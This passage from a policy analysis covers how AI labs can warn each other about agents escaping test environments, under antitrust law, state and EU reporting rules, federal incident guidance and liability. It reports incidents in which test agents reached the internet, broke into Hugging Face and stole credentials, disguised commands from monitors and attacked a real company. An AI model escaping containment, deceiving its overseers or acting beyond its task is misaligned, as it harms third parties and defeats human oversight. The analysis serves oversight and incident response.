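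A neutral intermediary can remove risky details before competitors see them. CERT/CC could receive the full report, including the model's name, and send other labs only a description of the fault and the checks for it. But an intermediary that passes on release dates can become the centre of an unlawful exchange of information, so it needs its own rules on what to remove.

An intermediary open to every lab would also avoid the complaint that a closed group is jointly refusing to deal with outsiders. ProMarket raises this concern about Project Glasswing, in which about 40 large companies share technical data and have access to an advanced Anthropic model. A smaller lab could make a similar complaint if the Forum's six members warned only each other about a dangerous fault.

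Labs can ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. In October 2014, the department issued a favourable letter for a platform on which companies could exchange cyber threat information. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Most of the experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel opposed having Congress grant an exemption, and several preferred guidance of this kind.

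Agency reviews take months, which is the usual objection to them. That is too slow for a particular incident, but not for a standing procedure. The labs could submit the blank form and a list of who would receive completed forms, then use the procedure for years. The agencies can also work quickly when they want to. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, they promised to answer requests about public health within seven days of receiving the necessary information. A letter from the agencies wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, but it would probably make them less eager to sue.

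Only legislation could bind everyone. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on 23 July, the day Anthropic began its review. It would protect exchanges of information about six kinds of AI security risk, one of which is the potential for an AI system to substantially reduce people's ability to monitor, control or contain it, including during testing. This wording would cover an agent's behaviour more clearly than the 2015 Act does, although lawyers might argue over whether one brief escape counts as a substantial reduction.

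The bill would also protect agreements to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI if the companies first notify the Justice Department in writing. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons. The department could still ask a court to stop a joint delay that was likely to make the risks worse.

The U.S. Senate bill's protection for information exchange doesn't permit boycotts or exchanges of prices and costs. Unlike the 2015 Act, the bill doesn't exclude information about future competitive planning. A lab could therefore share a test schedule with more confidence, if the schedule served a security purpose. It is less clear whether labs could jointly drop a contractor, because the restriction on boycotts doesn't apply to the bill's separate protection for agreements to limit testing.

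Congress can help labs tell each other about containment failures without settling the argument over joint slowdowns. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense bill earlier in the year, so the idea has had some support. An exemption for joint slowdowns will attract the most opposition, but labs don't need it to warn each other about a faulty test machine.

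Daniel makes a more modest suggestion, that Congress renew the 2015 Act unchanged for a medium term and then take the time to add new kinds of information for AI. For containment failures, the addition could be a single sentence confirming that a cybersecurity threat may come from an AI agent that a company is testing.

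## Legal duties to report, and their effect on voluntary sharing

Competition law limits what labs may tell their rivals, but it does not restrict their reports to governments, some of which now require AI developers to report serious incidents. These reports could serve much the same purpose as private warnings if they reached other labs, but at present the authorities that receive them mostly do not pass them on.

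### What each regime requires

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report an agent's escape (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026), so the American duties come from state law. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. Both set shorter reporting deadlines than California's law but define an incident in essentially the same way.

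The European Union's AI Act covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines where the Act's wording is general.

In October, the White House told AI developers to disclose any incident involving their models at once and to repair the damage promptly (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The instruction came from the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had submitted visa applications to a live government website.

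| Regime | What developers must report | To whom | How fast | Do other labs learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", most of which involve physical injury or a catastrophe | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only through an anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Essentially the same | A new state office, DIGIT | 72 hours | At most through the office's yearly reports |
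| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents" causing harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | Without undue delay | Not routinely |
| EU code of practice | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | The same | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Not routinely |
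| White House demand | Incidents involving a developer's models | Federal officials | Immediately | No arrangement announced |

The starting point of a deadline can matter as much as its length. California gives developers 15 days from the discovery of an incident. New York gives them only 72 hours, but according to the governor's announcement of the law, that period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A developer that takes three weeks to decide could therefore still meet New York's deadline. The EU code counts from when a developer becomes aware that its model was involved, which leaves less room for delay.

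"Immediately" is the shortest deadline, but it came without a form, an address or a clear legal basis. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process only a few days later, at its first formal meeting.

These duties all fall on model developers, so none of them required Irregular, which ran the faulty test machines, to report anything. Matias and Zhang (2026) criticise the New York law on similar grounds in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. They argue that reporting should cover the whole supply chain, and that thresholds based on computing power miss the risks that come from an agent's autonomy and tools. A contractor's duty to report would have been especially useful in this case, because only Irregular knew every client.

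The last column of the table matters most to other labs. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July, so a report under the code's five-day limit would have been due on 29 July. Irregular told OpenAI about the fault the same day. Even if Anthropic had reported to the AI Office on the first day, the EU rules would not have required it to tell OpenAI, Google or Meta.

### The Hugging Face incident under each definition

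Although OpenAI's agents had broken into a real company and taken credentials, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI.

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, stealing or tampering with a model's weights and losing control of a model, count only if they cause death or bodily injury. A third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and nothing suggests losses on that scale.

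The fourth kind is closer to what happened. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this. Some of OpenAI's agents disguised their commands, and ExploitGym is designed to test hacking, not to provoke deception of the people running it. But the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a few small experiments with disguised commands do so, and a lab's lawyers could easily conclude that they don't.

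The result would probably have been the same in New York and Illinois, since they use essentially the same definition. A shorter deadline doesn't matter if the law doesn't cover the incident. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the reporting threshold.

OpenAI notified the EU authorities, even though the AI Act's own definition of a serious incident may not have required it. That definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Stolen credentials don't clearly fit any of these. The code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that does fit. The European Commission's guidelines also include such breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines aren't binding.

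The results therefore differ because the rules cover different kinds of harm. California's law covers injuries to people and enormous losses, and the EU code also covers break-ins. OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, so the five-day limit would have ended on 25 July. The date it notified the AI Office does not seem to be public.

The EU rules may also not apply to private tests. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. Most of the activity at Hugging Face came from an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release, which would strengthen that argument.

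Neither the Act nor the code clearly covers strange behaviour that does no measurable damage. The Next Web observes that the incident in which OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki with messages does not fit cleanly into any of the code's categories.

### The ten federal practices

On 16 October, three US agencies published voluntary guidance for this kind of event, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). NIST is the national standards agency, and "super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's current term for advanced AI. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments.

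The agencies define an *SI control incident* as an event in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight their operator imposed, whether or not the event affects an outsider. The definition expressly includes agents that exploit a misconfiguration caused by human error. The agencies define a *near-miss* as an event that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming an incident.

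This is much broader than the state laws and would cover most of the summer's cases. The hardest to classify is the one in which Irregular invented a company that had the same name as a real one. The models were instructed to attack a company of that name, so one could argue that attacking the real one was not "uninstructed". The four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real and carried on are easier to classify.

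In its press release, NSA (2026) describes control incidents more narrowly, as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A security team that read only the press release might not count an escape without a victim, such as the one at OpenAI on 26 May, as a control incident.

The guidance arranges its ten practices in five stages:

- **Prepare:** (1) design and implement technical controls; (2) build organisational and personnel readiness.
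- **Detect:** (3) monitor for unexpected activity; (4) validate and secure the monitors.
- **Respond:** (5) preserve the evidence and study it; (6) stop the agents and limit the damage.
- **Recover:** (7) check the containment, and improve it, before any agent runs again.
- **Report:** (8) coordinate with affected parties; (9) notify government; (10) share information publicly.

Much of the first practice matches what went wrong in 2026. Operators should limit network access, with a strict allowlist where possible, and send any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. They should state the task's scope and limits, which Anthropic's instructions for the Irregular tests did not do. They should restrict communication between agents and look for places where agents could leave things for later runs. They should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

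The second practice covers severity scoring, drills and outside auditors. Developers following it would also create a channel for reports from affected third parties. The GitHub user who spotted malware from UK AISI's test would have had somewhere to report it, though only after working out whose agent it was.

The middle stages call for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did and an analysis of the root cause. Johnson says the agencies also warn against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, METR's president, had told Congress earlier in October that the industry relied almost entirely on AI monitors. The seventh practice might have helped OpenAI most, because the company restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July after blocking one flaw, and its agents were on the internet again the next day.

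The eighth practice, coordinating with affected parties, is the only one of the three reporting practices that can limit damage to a particular victim. In the Medicare case, coordination would have meant contacting Services Australia in August, when OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, and staying in touch while both sides investigated. Affected parties should also send clues to the developer's inbound channel, such as the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, which Hugging Face had found in its own investigation.

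The guidance's ninth practice, notifying government, creates channels to the three agencies for reporting both incidents and near-misses. This makes the guidance more useful than SB 53 for finding faults early. A developer could have used such a channel in May to report that agents had reached the internet, without first deciding whether anyone might die as a result. An agency that receives several such reports can also notice that they involve the same contractor or program, which a single lab often can't see.

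The tenth practice, sharing information publicly, informs other labs, but often too late to warn them. OpenAI published its full account of the Hugging Face breach 37 days after it first acknowledged its role.

None of the three reporting practices mentions other labs in its title. A lab with the same fault is an affected party only in a loose sense, because the fault may not have harmed it yet. Notifying the government could lead to a warning for other labs if an agency decided to pass the report on. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, still lists incident information sharing among the areas for future work, along with clarifying responsibilities among developers, deployers and users. For now, a lab that follows the practices should also add its competitors and contractors to its contact list.

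### What GovAI and OpenAI would change

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published its criticism on 18 September, before the federal guidance came out. It argues that existing regimes don't reliably ensure that developers report incidents, that independent investigators examine them, or that the rest of the industry learns from them. Several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements, but the public learned of the summer's incidents through outside research and disclosures by labs, victims and government evaluators, not through those requirements.

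GovAI makes seven proposals. The right-hand column of the table applies each of them to the events of 2026.

| GovAI's proposal | What it might have changed |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | OpenAI would have had to report its agents' first trip to the internet in May |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The Medicare breach by an internal agent would clearly qualify |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | Reviewers of the Hugging Face breach could have asked questions beyond the seven OpenAI agreed to |
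| Make it easier to attribute agents to their developer | Hugging Face might have known whom to call before 20 July |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Labs could search old runs more reliably |
| Pilot a *safe harbour*, meaning legal protection for those who report early and candidly | Lawyers would have less reason to delay a report |
| Require plans to fix failures, with follow-up, and share lessons across the industry | Other labs would have received findings without depending on OpenAI's choice to publish |

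Only the last proposal is designed to send information to other labs, and the word "lessons" suggests that it would arrive later than a warning would. Lessons can be shared after an investigation, but a lab with an open network connection needs to know the same day. GovAI's proposals would work better with a rule requiring an authority to send other labs a brief notice, without names, as soon as it sees that they may have the same fault.

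OpenAI also thinks the current arrangements are inadequate. In September it said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing what happens when its systems behave unexpectedly. It wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, and said it was working with dozens of government regulatory agencies. OpenAI's approach differs from GovAI's mainly in who would make the decisions. Common criteria would make labs' disclosures easier to compare, but a lab could still be the only one applying them to its own records.

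OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the Californian and European rules, describes how it makes such a decision. Staff triage a potential incident, investigate it, and then analyse whether the law requires a report and whether any other outreach is advisable, including under voluntary commitments. That wording would allow staff to contact another lab but does not require them to.

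Two details of the framework support GovAI's case for broader duties. First, it applies to models that OpenAI has released, but to internal models only "in some cases", although an internal model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Second, OpenAI gathers information for the authorities about reportable incidents from its investigation and remediation work. A company can do that within five days if it reports what it knows so far, but OpenAI waited 29 days to notify Services Australia because it wanted a fuller account first.

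### How liability discourages reporting

A useful incident report covers what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards were missing. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor could use the same facts to establish what the company knew and when. Monroy, a jury consultant, warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

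Companies may fear more legal liability than they actually face. The main US computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and it is hard to say who intended the access when an agent acts alone. Fischer and Presta think companies mostly bear no responsibility for such attacks at present. But a lawyer asked to approve a warning at short notice can't rule out a negligence suit, and investigations are expensive even for a company that eventually wins.

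By early September, California's attorney general was reportedly looking into the Hugging Face hack, and 15 states had demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence. In Europe, the AI Office judged OpenAI's report on the breach insufficient. Fischer and Presta say it then opened an investigation. This was presumably an informal inquiry, because on 4 December Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission was still planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, as soon as that month.

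Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and into other systems. OpenAI had also notified the AI Office, although it was unclear whether it had to. The Commission has good reason to examine such serious incidents, and an authority that accepted every report without question would soon receive poor ones. Still, a competitor could easily conclude that disclosing an incident leads to an investigation. Google, which confirmed its three intrusions only after a newspaper asked, does not appear in the accounts of the Commission's plans.

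Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab finds an old break-in that nobody else has noticed. Reporting it will cost 10 units in legal fees, penalties and bad press. Staying silent costs nothing unless the truth comes out, in which case the penalty is 30 units. Silence therefore costs less on average if the chance of exposure is below one in three. A safe harbour that halves the cost of reporting lowers that threshold to one in six, and so does doubling the penalty for concealment.

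Heavier penalties discourage labs from searching their old transcripts, since a lab that never searches them has nothing to conceal. Anthropic found its incidents, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach, by voluntarily reviewing old runs. Other labs will do less of this if every discovery leads to a fine. Heavier penalties therefore need to come with a duty to keep and search records, or with protection for those who report what they find.

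So far, the threat of investigation hasn't stopped the largest labs from publishing. OpenAI disclosed six more cases on 16 September, after the states had become involved, and Anthropic reported a group of its own cases in October. The threat may discourage private warnings to competitors more, because a lab gets no public credit for them and outsiders can't tell when it fails to send one. It may also deter smaller developers more easily. Matias and Zhang say the RAISE Act gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting, and recommend cheaper reporting systems and strong rules on conflicts of interest.

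The White House appears to have changed its approach within weeks. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says that in mid-November the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. Emergent is a software company that runs a news page, so the details need confirmation. Even if the account is accurate, the advice wouldn't bind state attorneys general, private plaintiffs or the European Commission.

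The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already offers some protection. Besides its antitrust provision, it shields companies from lawsuits over sharing a threat indicator in the way the Act allows. It also bars federal and state agencies from regulating a company's lawful activities using indicators that the company gave the federal government. But the Act doesn't protect the conduct that made the warning necessary, so a lab could safely send its rivals the signs of an agent's attack and still be sued by the company that the agent attacked.

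### Protected reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

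The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of that accident. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first collected the reports itself, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the regulator that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send it accounts of mistakes and close calls. Its analysts remove the names, study the reports and send out alerts about hazards.

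The system protects people who report in two main ways. First, the FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. Second, if the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it will normally waive the penalty for someone who reported it within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the person must have had no other in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation, but the waiver gives pilots a reason to report promptly.

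Aviation also keeps learning from a crash separate from assigning blame for it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents independently, and its reports on probable cause are not admissible in lawsuits for damages. Plaintiffs can still sue, but they must rely on other evidence. A similar rule for independent reviews of AI incidents would address part of Hoefer's concern without removing a victim's right to compensation.

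*AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) uses aviation, nuclear power and potentially dangerous biological research as models for mandatory reporting. Developers would define incidents in advance and promptly report them to a government agency, which would help contain them. Developers would then strengthen their defences. This proposal borrows aviation's compulsory reporting, whereas GovAI's safe harbour is closer to aviation's protected reporting. Aviation has both kinds of reporting, which is probably why each works as well as it does.

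The comparison with NASA's system is weakest on who does the reporting. That system protects an individual who made a mistake at work, while the airline remains answerable for its training and maintenance. After a containment failure, the reporter is usually the company that designed the test, chose the contractor and profits from the model. Waiving its penalty would excuse the party best able to prevent the next failure. A closer equivalent would protect an engineer who reports an odd network log over a manager's objections.

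Anonymity is also harder to keep among a handful of labs than among thousands of pilots. And the protection for pilots does not cover accidents. Under the same rule, OpenAI could have had protection for a report on 26 May, when its agents had reached the internet and done no known harm, but not for the break-in at Hugging Face. That limit would be sensible because it would reward labs for reporting before anyone gets hurt.

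The largest difference between aviation and AI is that airlines can't hide a crash. Radar records, passengers and wreckage are outside the airline's control, and the NTSB has legal power to collect evidence. Voluntary reporting therefore only has to cover the close calls that would otherwise be missed. In AI, the lab may hold the only complete record even of a successful break-in, so a safe harbour alone would let the lab decide whether to report serious cases.
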